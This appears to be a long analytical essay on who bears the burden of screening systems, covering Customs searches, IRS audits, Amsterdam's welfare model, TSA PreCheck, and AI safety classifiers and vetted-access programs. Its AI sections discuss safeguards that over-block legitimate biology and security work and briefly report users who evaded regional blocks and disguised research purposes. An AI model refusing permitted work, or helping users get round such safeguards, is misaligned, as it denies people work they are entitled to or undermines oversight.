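Customs changed its rules in 1999, after complaints and lawsuits. Supervisors now had to approve pat-downs for contraband, and port directors had to approve taking a passenger to a medical facility for a search. Customs also replaced a list of 43 suspicious signs with six broad categories, retrained its inspectors and offered body scans at some airports. GAO had recommended that Customs compare the characteristics of the people it searched with what the searches found, and use the comparison to improve its criteria. Customs agreed but relied on closer supervision instead.

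The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) includes Customs figures from before and after the changes.

| | Fiscal 1999 | Fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal searches of air passengers | 23,108 | 9,013 |
| Share that found a violation | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Drug seizures from these searches | 514 | 645 |
| Black passengers, as a share of searches with race recorded | 21% | 27% |
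| White passengers, as a share of searches with race recorded | 35% | 31% |

About 14,000 fewer people went through a search that found no violation, while drug seizures rose by a quarter. Customs therefore probably didn't need all of its earlier searches to catch as many smugglers as it did.

A before-and-after comparison can't show which change was responsible, or whether the new rules were responsible at all. Searches averaged about 51,000 a year in fiscal 1997 and 1998, and had already fallen by more than half in fiscal 1999, when the new rules applied for only part of the year. Lawsuits and bad publicity alone may have made inspectors more careful. Seizures could also have risen because more people were smuggling drugs, in which case Customs might have been missing a larger share of smugglers than before. Only random checks could show whether it was. The inspector general did not verify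 the Customs data or investigate why the share of searches that found a violation ranged from 3 percent in San Francisco to 52 percent in Miami.

The reforms also reduced the number of innocent people searched, but did not clearly make the burden more equal. Black passengers' share of searches rose in fiscal 2000 and reached 32 percent in the first eight months of fiscal 2001. Customs did not know the race of all arriving passengers and had no record of race for 2,666 of the searches in 1999, so we can't tell from these shares whether unequal treatment got worse.

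The Washington Times' *Customs Says New Procedures Reduce Bias* (2000) reports more encouraging figures. Between fiscal 1998 and 2000, searches of Black passengers fell by 60 percent while seizures from them rose by 5 percent, so a search of a Black passenger became about 2.6 times as likely to lead to a seizure. For Hispanic passengers, searches fell by 82 percent and seizures rose by 71 percent.

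### What hit rates can show about bias

Comparing hit rates across groups is called the outcome test. If officers need less evidence to search members of one group, they will search more innocent people in that group, and its hit rate should be lower. By this test, the customs x-rays were biased against Black women, and the strip searches were biased against White men.

The test is flawed because a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while bias concerns the least evidence officers will accept before searching someone. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 15 percent chance of carrying contraband, regardless of group. The people they search in two groups might look like this.

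| Group | Searched with a 20% chance | Searched with a 60% chance | Carrying contraband | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 28 | 28% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 52 | 52% |

The outcome test would suggest bias against group A even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone, because group A has more people slightly above the threshold.

The test can also miss bias. Suppose officers search members of group A who have at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband, but search members of group B only if the chance is at least 30 percent. They search 100 people in group A, 40 with a 10 percent chance and 60 with a 60 percent chance, and find contraband on 40. They search 100 people in group B, all with a 40 percent chance, and also find contraband on 40. The hit rates are the same, even though the officers' threshold for searching was three times as high for group B.

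A better test would compare only the people officers almost didn't search. Customs inspectors did not give passengers numerical scores, so nobody could pick these people out. An AI company's classifier does produce scores, so the company could take the flags just above its threshold and compare, for example, what share are correct for requests in English and in Spanish. If 5 percent of the English flags and 1 percent of the Spanish flags were correct, the company would in effect be demanding less evidence against Spanish speakers, even though the threshold was the same for everyone. This comparison would need reviewers who judge requests equally well in both languages.

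Bias and burden are also separate questions. In the first example, officers treat both groups alike but search 72 innocent people in group A and 48 in group B. Members of group A may reasonably object even if no officer has done anything unfair.

### US tax audits and the choice of target

In the tax system, the choice of what to screen for caused a large part of an unequal burden. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

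The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race. The researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They then calculated the gap in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability, which tends to overstate it. The true gap lies between the two results if certain statistical conditions hold. The researchers tested these conditions on North Carolina voter records, which include race.

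Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Software selects most of these returns for audit without using race, so the IRS was probably not treating identical returns differently. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underpayment don't fully explain the gap.

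To find out why, the researchers used returns that the IRS had audited at random, which show what errors people made. They simulated four ways of choosing 1.45 percent of EITC returns, about the share the IRS audited. Two ranked returns by how much the taxpayer had overclaimed in refundable credits, which can pay people more than they owe in tax. The other two ranked returns by all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income.

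| How the returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap because a system that looks for overclaimed credits mostly finds mistakes about children, while one that looks for all missing tax mostly finds hidden income. Audits reduced the number of children claimed on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Family structure may explain part of this difference, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately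 not Black.

Even if the IRS could identify overclaimed credits perfectly, it would audit Black claimants almost twice as often as others, and prediction errors widen that gap. The IRS uses birth records to check a child's parentage, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, so an honest father may look suspicious because his child's birth record is incomplete.

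Looking for all missing tax would cost the IRS nearly ten times as much for the same number of audits, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about 370 dollars, compared with 23 dollars for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but their estimate covers tax that auditors say people owe, not tax that the government manages to collect. A government may also have good reasons to protect a benefit program from improper claims. Which target to pursue is a policy choice that can't be settled by making the software more accurate. The outcome test can't settle it either, because it relies on the agency's own definition of a hit.

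The IRS acknowledged the racial gap in 2023, cut the number of EITC audits and began testing new ways of selecting returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed these efforts in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and found that the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the gap. As at Customs, fewer checks meant that fewer innocent people were checked, but the ratio between groups could have stayed the same. Hood (September 2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups.

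### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam tried to prevent an unequal burden before its system went live. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to select some for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also consulted outside experts and let journalists test the model.

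Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |

Whether this model was biased against Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the outcome test suggests bias against Dutch people. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch.

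No adjustment could have made an imperfect model perform equally for both groups on every measure. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Because these base rates differ, a model with the same detection and false positive rates for both groups would have different precision for each.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalize the last measure in the table, the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of serious errors by applicants from non-Western countries and more weight to such cases among Western applicants. In testing, this removed most of the gap between the groups. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

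The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and a different bias appeared.

| Stage | Groups more likely to get a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Retrained model, in testing | Little difference by nationality |
| Retrained model, in live use | Women and Dutch nationals |

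In live use, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

It isn't clear why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the model may have learned from a group too different from ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but might not have removed the new bias. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because each group had fairly few wrong flags among the 1,600 applications. A successful test on old applications did not predict what happened with new ones. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone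 won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened.

After Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot, it went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision. A council representing welfare recipients wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would have applied even if the errors had been more equal.

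### Which users AI safeguards flag

At launch, the burden of Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 depended almost entirely on what a user worked on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis found that requests fell back to the weaker model on about 8 percent of tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI reported that the safeguards blocked nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

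Vals AI also scored the model twice, once counting the weaker model's answers and once counting every block as a failure. The choice of method barely changed the overall score but made a very large difference on graduate-level science questions.

| Test | With the weaker model's answers | With blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 93.2% | 55.6% |

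The overall index is an average, so it can't be used to judge the burden on a biologist. On its own, it would suggest that the safeguards place almost no burden on users. The results come from test questions rather than real conversations, so they don't show how many people the safeguards affected.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

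The update probably made the burden smaller and more concentrated. Suppose that, of every 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 850 involved health, teaching or clinical questions and 150 involved virology or toxicology research. If the update removed the first group, total fallbacks would fall by 85 percent, but the researchers would have as many as before, and their share would rise from 15 percent to 100 percent. These numbers are invented, but the 85 percent figure is compatible with professional researchers gaining nothing. Determining whether they benefited would require data on the reduction for each kind of user.

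More accurate classifiers can help these researchers only up to a point. Anthropic deliberately blocks research questions that could also help someone make a weapon, so a flag on an honest virologist may count as correct. The researcher bears the burden because of what the classifier is designed to detect, much as Black taxpayers did when the IRS looked for overclaimed credits. A classifier that looked for harmful intent would burden researchers less, but intent is much harder to detect than a topic, and malicious users can hide it. Blocking so broadly may be justified for weapons that could kill many people, but Anthropic should still count the blocked research as a harm caused by its policy, even though the classifier made no mistake.

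Safeguards could also burden people because of how they write or describe themselves. A classifier trained mostly on English might give the same harmless question a higher score in another language or dialect. The score might also rise when users say they are nurses, soldiers or teenagers. A company could test this by writing many harmless requests, changing only the language, dialect or stated identity, and comparing how often the classifier flags each version.

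Such a test would have to be large. If a safeguard wrongly flags 0.05 percent of English requests and 0.1 percent of requests in another language, 10,000 requests in each would produce about five and ten false flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 requests in each, the totals would be about 50 and 100, which would be convincing evidence of a real difference. Given Amsterdam's experience, the company should also repeat the comparison on real traffic once the safeguard is running.

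### How much harm a false flag does

When a flagged Fable 5 request falls back to another capable model, the user still gets an answer, often within seconds. A single fallback does far less harm than a customs search or a lost benefit. A passenger sent for an x-ray had to go to a medical facility, and Customs might hold them for hours. When the IRS audits a return before paying a refund, it usually freezes the refund until the audit ends, and many of the people affected have low incomes. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand benefit applicants' bank records, call them in for interviews and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, but they could still delay payment.

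This comparison changes when the same person is flagged repeatedly. Suppose each fallback adds two minutes of work. Someone who has one a month loses 24 minutes a year, but a toxicologist who has 20 every working day loses about 160 hours. The toxicologist may also be left with problems that only the stronger model could have solved. An AI company should therefore count false flags per user as well as per request, because a false positive rate of 0.05 percent could mean that many users each see one mistake or that a few users see so many that they can hardly work.

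Fallbacks are also the mildest response an AI company uses. Users who lose their accounts can lose access to paid work, and a mistaken report to the police could do as much harm as a customs search or more. Companies need to measure separately who gets flagged for these harsher responses, because a group that sees few fallbacks might still see many bans.

### Ways to challenge a flag

An appeal helps most when the screener can undo the harm. Taxpayers who disagree with an audit can go to the IRS appeals office or to federal court, and can get their money if they win. Welfare decisions can be reversed too. In 1984, according to the Pulitzer Center's investigation, the authorities cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a Dutch single mother, after a neighbor who worked for the welfare office secretly watched her home. She went to court and won.

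Nobody can undo a strip search, so the main protection has to come beforehand. The U.S. Customs Service required a supervisor's approval for a strip search. For an x-ray, it required both the port director's approval and the passenger's consent, or a court order. Drug War Chronicle's *Report Says Customs Targeted Black Women for Drug Searches* (2000) says that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a judge to approve strip searches as well. Passengers could complain afterwards, and Customs set up a unit to handle and track complaints. More than 1,300 Black women joined a lawsuit over searches at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Complaints and lawsuits like these helped change the rules for later passengers.

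A right of appeal doesn't help everyone equally, and the people who are falsely flagged most often may be the least able to use it. The IRS conducts most audits by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean that the claim was wrong. Low-income taxpayers may have trouble understanding the letter, finding the documents or getting expert help.

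For AI services, appeals make sense for some responses to a flag but not for others. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, which can cut off access for months. Bricken and colleagues' developer guide for the launch of Fable 5 mentions no appeal against a single blocked request. It advises developers to retry on the weaker model, since resending the request to Fable 5 only triggers another block. This is reasonable for an occasional user, because an appeal would be more trouble than using the weaker model.

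Few people will report small mistakes, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a safeguard makes few of them. The company has to look for them itself by having people review a sample of its flags. A toxicologist with 20 fallbacks a day also gains little from winning an appeal about one of them. The toxicologist needs the company to change how it screens the whole account, which it can do only if it can check who the user is.

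## Does lighter screening for vetted people help?

Lighter screening for vetted people improves security only if few wrongdoers pass the vetting and the screener spends the time saved on everyone else. Since 2011, a trusted-traveler program at US airports has given lighter screening to people the government considers low risk. Auditors found that the program soon included people whose backgrounds nobody had checked. AI companies expanded vetted access in 2026, partly because their safeguards kept flagging people doing legitimate work.

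### What happens to the time saved

Suppose an airport has 1,000 minutes of officer time for 1,000 passengers. A one-minute check for everyone catches 50 percent of armed attackers. The airport then vets half of its passengers and gives them a half-minute check, which catches 30 percent. This frees 250 minutes, enough for officers to search 100 of the 500 unvetted passengers more closely. The closer search takes an extra two and a half minutes per passenger and catches 80 percent.

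| Use of the 250 minutes | Unvetted attackers caught | Vetted attackers caught | Share of attackers with vetted status at which the program stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lines or lower costs | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Closer searches at random | 56% | 30% | 23% |
| Closer searches by a score that picks out half of the unvetted attackers | 65% | 30% | 43% |

Let v be the share of attackers who have vetted status, g the percentage points gained against unvetted attackers, and l the points lost against vetted ones. The program improves security when

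v < g / (g + l)

If the vetting were worthless, half of all attackers would be vetted, the same share as among all passengers, and the airport would catch fewer attackers than before in every row.

The top row matters because agencies want to save money. The TSA meant to concentrate on higher-risk passengers, but GAO found that it had also estimated how much money expedited screening would save in fiscal 2015. Those savings make flights safer only if the TSA spends them on screening other passengers.

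Sheldon Jacobson and Adrian Lee go further, arguing that intensive screening of everyone can make air travel less secure. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer*, their model assigns limited screening resources to passengers whose risk is uncertain. When authorities don't know where the next threat will come from, they tend to overestimate passengers' risk, so they put too much effort into screening low-risk people and too little into screening high-risk ones. In the airport above, officers have time to search only 100 people, so a system that rated 400 of the 500 unvetted passengers as high risk would give them little help in choosing whom to search.

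Jacobson and Lee's solution is to rate each passenger's risk relative to that of other passengers. Very few passengers are terrorists, so an absolute probability would be tiny and hard to estimate, but officers only need to know whom to search first. In simulations, three algorithms based on this idea reduced the damage from errors in estimating risk, and risk-based screening raised expected security. They also considered attackers who try to blend in with a high-risk crowd.

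The argument assumes that resources are fixed. A government that paid for enough officers and machines could examine everyone intensively and catch at least as many attackers, though Jacobson calls the cost "prohibitive". The argument also assumes that the ratings rank people roughly correctly by risk. A simulation can show how much errors in the ratings would matter, but not how large those errors are at real airports.

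### Who got into PreCheck

The TSA began its PreCheck program in October 2011. GAO reported in 2014 that passengers in the expedited lanes could keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on, and leave laptops and permitted liquids in their bags. They still walked through a metal detector. The TSA had three ways of deciding who qualified.

| Route | What the TSA relied on | When it decided |
|---|---|---|
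| Lists of known travelers | Checks on people who had volunteered personal information | Before the trip |
| Automated risk assessment | A score calculated for every passenger from information the TSA already had | Before each flight |
| Managed Inclusion | Random selection, behavior detection officers, and either dogs or explosives trace tests | At the checkpoint |

Only the lists involve vetting in the ordinary sense, and the TSA relied mainly on them at first. Participation grew slowly until October 2013, when the number of passengers getting expedited screening rose by about 300 percent after the TSA had begun using other methods more widely, including the automated assessment of all passengers. Much of PreCheck's growth therefore came from people who were not on the lists and about whom the TSA knew less.

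One notorious felon got expedited screening this way. Homeland Security Today reports that an officer recognized the traveler, whose boarding pass carried the PreCheck mark, and alerted a supervisor, who told the officer to take no action. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the TSA had never vetted the traveler through the PreCheck application program, and the traveler had not come through Managed Inclusion either, which leaves the automated assessment. One case doesn't show how often the score was wrong, but here the officer had better information than the score was based on, and the supervisor followed the score anyway.

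### Managed Inclusion

In November 2012, the TSA introduced Managed Inclusion, which sent passengers through the expedited lanes even though the agency had not rated them low risk before they reached the airport. Instead of a background check, the TSA used dogs or trace tests to check whether passengers had handled explosives, while officers watched for suspicious behavior. These checks could be a reasonable substitute if bombs were the only threat. But neither a dog nor a trace test would detect a knife, so officers would have to rely on the passenger's behavior and the lighter physical check.

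GAO found that the TSA had tested each layer separately and judged it effective, but had not tested the whole process. The combined effect depends on how often the layers miss the same people. Two layers that each stop 60 percent of attackers will together stop 84 percent if their misses are independent, but only 60 percent if they miss the same people. One of the layers was behavior detection, which GAO had already criticized for lack of evidence.

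In October 2014, the TSA was about to begin testing the full Managed Inclusion process but couldn't tell GAO which airports it would use, how it would choose them or how long the tests would take. GAO recommended a properly designed evaluation, and the department agreed. By June 2016, the TSA had been sending passengers through the process for more than three years. GAO reported that by then the agency had changed the algorithm behind its automated assessment, restricted Managed Inclusion to airports with dog teams, and drawn up test plans that followed established practice.

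The inspector general made broader complaints in testimony published by DHS OIG (2015). He criticized the TSA's "problematic implementation of risk assessment rules", including its management of PreCheck, and described failures that his office had discovered partly through covert tests. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a lawmaker quoted his summary of tests from September 2015, in which he blamed technology, procedures and human error, and found "layers of security simply missing". These tests make lighter screening harder to defend, because it relies on a basic check that was already failing. But they covered TSA screening in general, so they don't show that the expedited lanes were worse than the ordinary ones.

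Some of PreCheck's supporters shared these doubts. In another hearing, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives said the program should keep expanding but named Managed Inclusion among the initiatives that failed to balance growth with cost, convenience and security.

Customs services offer importers similar benefits. The US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, for example, promises fewer cargo inspections to companies that meet its security standards. If customs officers find few violations by certified companies, that is weak evidence that certification works, because officers inspect these companies' cargo less often and careful companies are probably more likely to apply.

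### Stolen status and unequal access

A common objection to trusted-traveler programs is that they give attackers an identity worth stealing or a person worth recruiting. PreCheck makes such attacks easier in one respect, because the boarding pass shows whether the passenger will get expedited screening, so a terrorist group can find out without the trial runs that Chakrabarti and Strauss imagined.

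Defenders of these programs reply that vetted passengers still get a basic check, and that officers can randomly select some of them for the standard one. In the example above, doing this for one vetted passenger in five would raise the share of vetted attackers caught from 30 percent to 34 percent. That is a small improvement against a group that can recruit whomever it wants. The better reply is that recruiting is difficult, because the group needs someone with a clean record who is willing to take part, and each person it approaches may go to the police.

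People also object that vetting favors those with documents, money and institutions behind them. PreCheck applicants must pay a fee and prove who they are. Unvetted passengers may end up worse off than before, because screeners use the time saved on vetted passengers to search the rest more closely. In the example, the share of unvetted passengers who get a closer search rises from zero to one in five once the program starts.

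The automated assessment partly addresses this objection because it offers lighter screening to people who never applied or paid. But it relies on less information, and it was apparently how the felon got through. The TSA could check applicants thoroughly and subsidize the fee for people who can't afford it. That would be fairer without weakening the vetting, though it would still exclude people who lack the right papers.

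### Anthropic's verification programs

In an AI service, lighter screening for vetted users mainly saves reviewers' time, which is scarcer than computing capacity. Anthropic's classifiers add little computation, so skipping them for some users would free hardly any capacity. Suppose a biology classifier produces 1,000 flags a day, of which two are on harmful requests. If 700 of the false flags come from researchers whom the company can vet and screen more lightly, the share of flags that are on harmful requests rises from 0.2 to 0.67 percent, and the researchers get their work done. If one of the two harmful requests comes from a user who also passes the vetting, the share rises only to 0.33 percent, and that user gets a more helpful model.

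In August 2026, Anthropic was still building such a program for biologists. *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company was working with the US government on access to the Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology-related work. Security teams apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program.

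Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos, so approval changes the safeguards but not the model's underlying abilities. Mythos scored 75.3 percent on a benchmark of scientific tasks and Fable scored 74.6 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference is therefore small for most scientists, but this average, like those discussed earlier, is a poor guide to what a virologist gains.

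Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In a September letter to a customer in the cybersecurity program, Anthropic (2026) said it would still block prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware, whatever the customer's status. If work within the approved scope is blocked, the customer can submit a form and staff will review that particular block. The developer guide for Fable 5's launch mentioned no such review for ordinary users.

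Anthropic also stores prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Some companies have zero data retention contracts, which bar a supplier from keeping their data. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers in the cybersecurity program who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. These customers therefore have the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic's staff have the least opportunity to examine their past exchanges.

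Vetted users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 because of US export controls, then restored it for some US organizations after the government approved.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI admits individuals as well as organizations to its security program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for members who provide further evidence that they defend computer systems for a living, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief US reports that the top tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on some security tasks. Anthropic's benchmark table now lists a successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

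A business applies through a form that asks who it is, what its relationship with OpenAI is and how it plans to use the program. Under OpenAI's published terms, the answers become part of the customer's contract. This gives OpenAI a clear basis for ending access if the customer lied, but it doesn't help OpenAI discover the lie.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about use it can't see. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may place extra restrictions on some capabilities for customers with zero data retention, even after approving them. OpenAI's policy seems sounder, because a company that relaxes its safeguards depends more on noticing misuse later. But a bank defending its network may have good reasons not to let an outside company store descriptions of the network's weaknesses.

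| | Anthropic, life sciences | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Life science professionals | Security teams | Individual professionals and organizations |
| What changes | More permissive biology safeguards | Advanced cybersecurity abilities | Fewer restrictions, depending on the tier |
| What monitoring remains | 30 days of stored exchanges on Mythos by default | The same, except for some customers with zero data retention | Possible extra limits where OpenAI can't see the use |

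The available figures mostly describe the size of these programs. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The figures don't show how many applicants the companies refuse, how long honest applicants wait, or how often approved users misuse their access. A large program could therefore be working very well or admitting nearly everyone who applies.

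### Does an affiliation predict a safe request?

A job at a laboratory makes it more likely that someone has an honest reason to ask about pathogens, but Anthropic's investigations suggest that it is much weaker evidence about any particular request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. The company banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

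The people in these five cases were "working scientists", according to KEYT. They had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, which involved subjects such as bird flu and new toxins. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that could be a concern. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

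These cases don't show that vetting fails. A check of identity and location might well have excluded people who were hiding their location, and some of them may have been doing harmless science. But a company that accepted a scientific career as enough proof of good intentions might have approved them. Government weapons programs are a harder problem because their scientists can have real degrees and employers. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have such programs.

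Expertise also changes how much harm a user could do. A vetted airline passenger could do no more damage with a bomb than anyone else, but a trained virologist may be far more able to use a dangerous answer. Suppose one unvetted user in 10,000 is malicious and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. The chance of a successful attack is then 1 in 10 million per user. If only one vetted scientist in 100,000 is malicious but has a 1 in 50 chance of success, the chance is 1 in 5 million, twice as high. This comparison overstates the danger from the model if the scientist would have succeeded without it. Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so even a skilled scientist could gain something from it.

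An AI company learns less about each employee by approving their organization than by vetting them individually. If 150 approved organizations each gave access to 500 employees, and one employee in 10,000 misused that access or lost control of an account each year, there would be seven or eight cases a year. The AI company can reduce this risk by approving named people within each organization and removing their access when they leave.

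Airport background checks look for criminal convictions and links to terrorism, but attackers are so rare that it is hard to test whether a clean record predicts a safe flight. An AI company can compare a vetted user's requests with the purpose the user declared, which airports can't do. A hospital laboratory approved for vaccine research has no obvious need for help breaking into a computer network, so its approval shouldn't cover that. Anthropic's separate programs for biology and cybersecurity make such limits possible. These limits help less within one field, because a request about making a virus more transmissible might fit a vaccine laboratory's declared purpose and still be dangerous.

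## How can a screener find out what it misses?

A screener can find out what it misses by checking some of the cases it would normally let through, staging threats of its own, or following up on what happened later. Otherwise, it learns the truth only about the cases it flagged. A customs service, for example, doesn't know what was in the suitcases it didn't open. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded answer for a case.

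### Learning only from past hits

Suppose 10,000 travelers arrive by each of two routes, and 100 on each route are smuggling. Officers believe route A is the dangerous one, so they search 900 travelers there and 100 on route B, choosing at random within each route. On average, they get these results.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 100 | 100 |
| Travelers searched | 900 | 100 |
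| Smugglers caught | 9 | 1 |
| Smugglers missed | 91 | 99 |

Nine of the ten smugglers caught came by route A, which seems to confirm what the officers believed. If the service divides next year's searches in proportion to this year's seizures, it will again search 900 travelers on route A and 100 on route B, and get the same result. Software trained on these records would wrongly rate route A nine times as risky as route B if its designers counted every unsearched traveler as innocent.

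An analyst could correct the error by dividing seizures by searches, which gives a hit rate of 1 percent on both routes. But with only 100 searches a year on route B, the service would catch nobody there in more than a third of years. After one such year it might stop searching route B, and then no seizure could show that it was wrong. If smugglers noticed and switched to route B, seizures would fall, and the service might conclude that smuggling had become rarer.

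The US Customs Service ran this risk. GAO found that the agency's old list of 43 suspicious signs came partly from past seizures, and that the airport units that picked out passengers before they landed also drew on past seizures. If the list had blind spots, more seizures of the same kind could not have revealed them.

An AI company would have the same problem if it trained each new classifier only on exchanges the old one had flagged. Anthropic partly avoids this by generating artificial examples from written rules. These examples can include misuse that no classifier has caught, but probably not misuse that nobody at the company has thought of.

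### Random inspections at US borders

Customs began a program of random inspections called COMPEX (Compliance Examination) in 1995. Inspectors thoroughly examine a random sample of the travelers whom they would otherwise have let through. Customs then applies the violation rate in this sample to everyone it let through:

estimated misses = violation rate in the random sample × travelers let through

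interception rate = violations caught / (violations caught + estimated misses)

Suppose a million cars cross the border. Officers search 20,000 that look suspicious and find 400 violations. They also search 10,000 of the remaining 980,000 at random and find ten, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, the targeted searches missed an estimated 980 violations, so the interception rate is 400 out of 1,380, or 29 percent. The targeted searches had a hit rate of 2 percent, 20 times that of the random ones, but still missed most violations.

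Customs used the ratio between the two hit rates to judge its airports and set a national goal of ten to one for fiscal 2002. GAO's report from 2000 gives the ratios for four airports.

| Airport | Fiscal 1997 | Fiscal 1998 | Airport's goal for 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.35 | 14.80 | 5 |
| New York (JFK) | 1.46 | 3.30 | 5 |
| Chicago (O'Hare) | 14.21 | 13.12 | 10 |
| Miami | 5.30 | 6.30 | 10 |

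Targeting beat random selection at all four airports, though only slightly at JFK in 1997. The jump at Los Angeles may be partly due to chance. At large ports, Customs randomly inspected about 12,000 passengers a year. If one passenger in 1,000 had a violation, the sample would contain about 12 violations, and a count that small could easily be 6 one year and 18 the next.

The ratio is also a poor target for managers. An airport can raise it by searching only the most suspicious passengers, which improves the hit rate but lets more smugglers through. The interception rate doesn't have this weakness. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports both measures for fiscal 2000.

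| | Effectiveness of targeted searches relative to random ones | Serious violations intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Airports | 15.6 times | 20.4% |
| Land crossings | 12.6 times | 15.3% |

Customs had passed its ten-to-one goal two years early but was still missing about four in five serious violations. Both results are possible if inspectors targeted only 1 or 2 percent of travelers.

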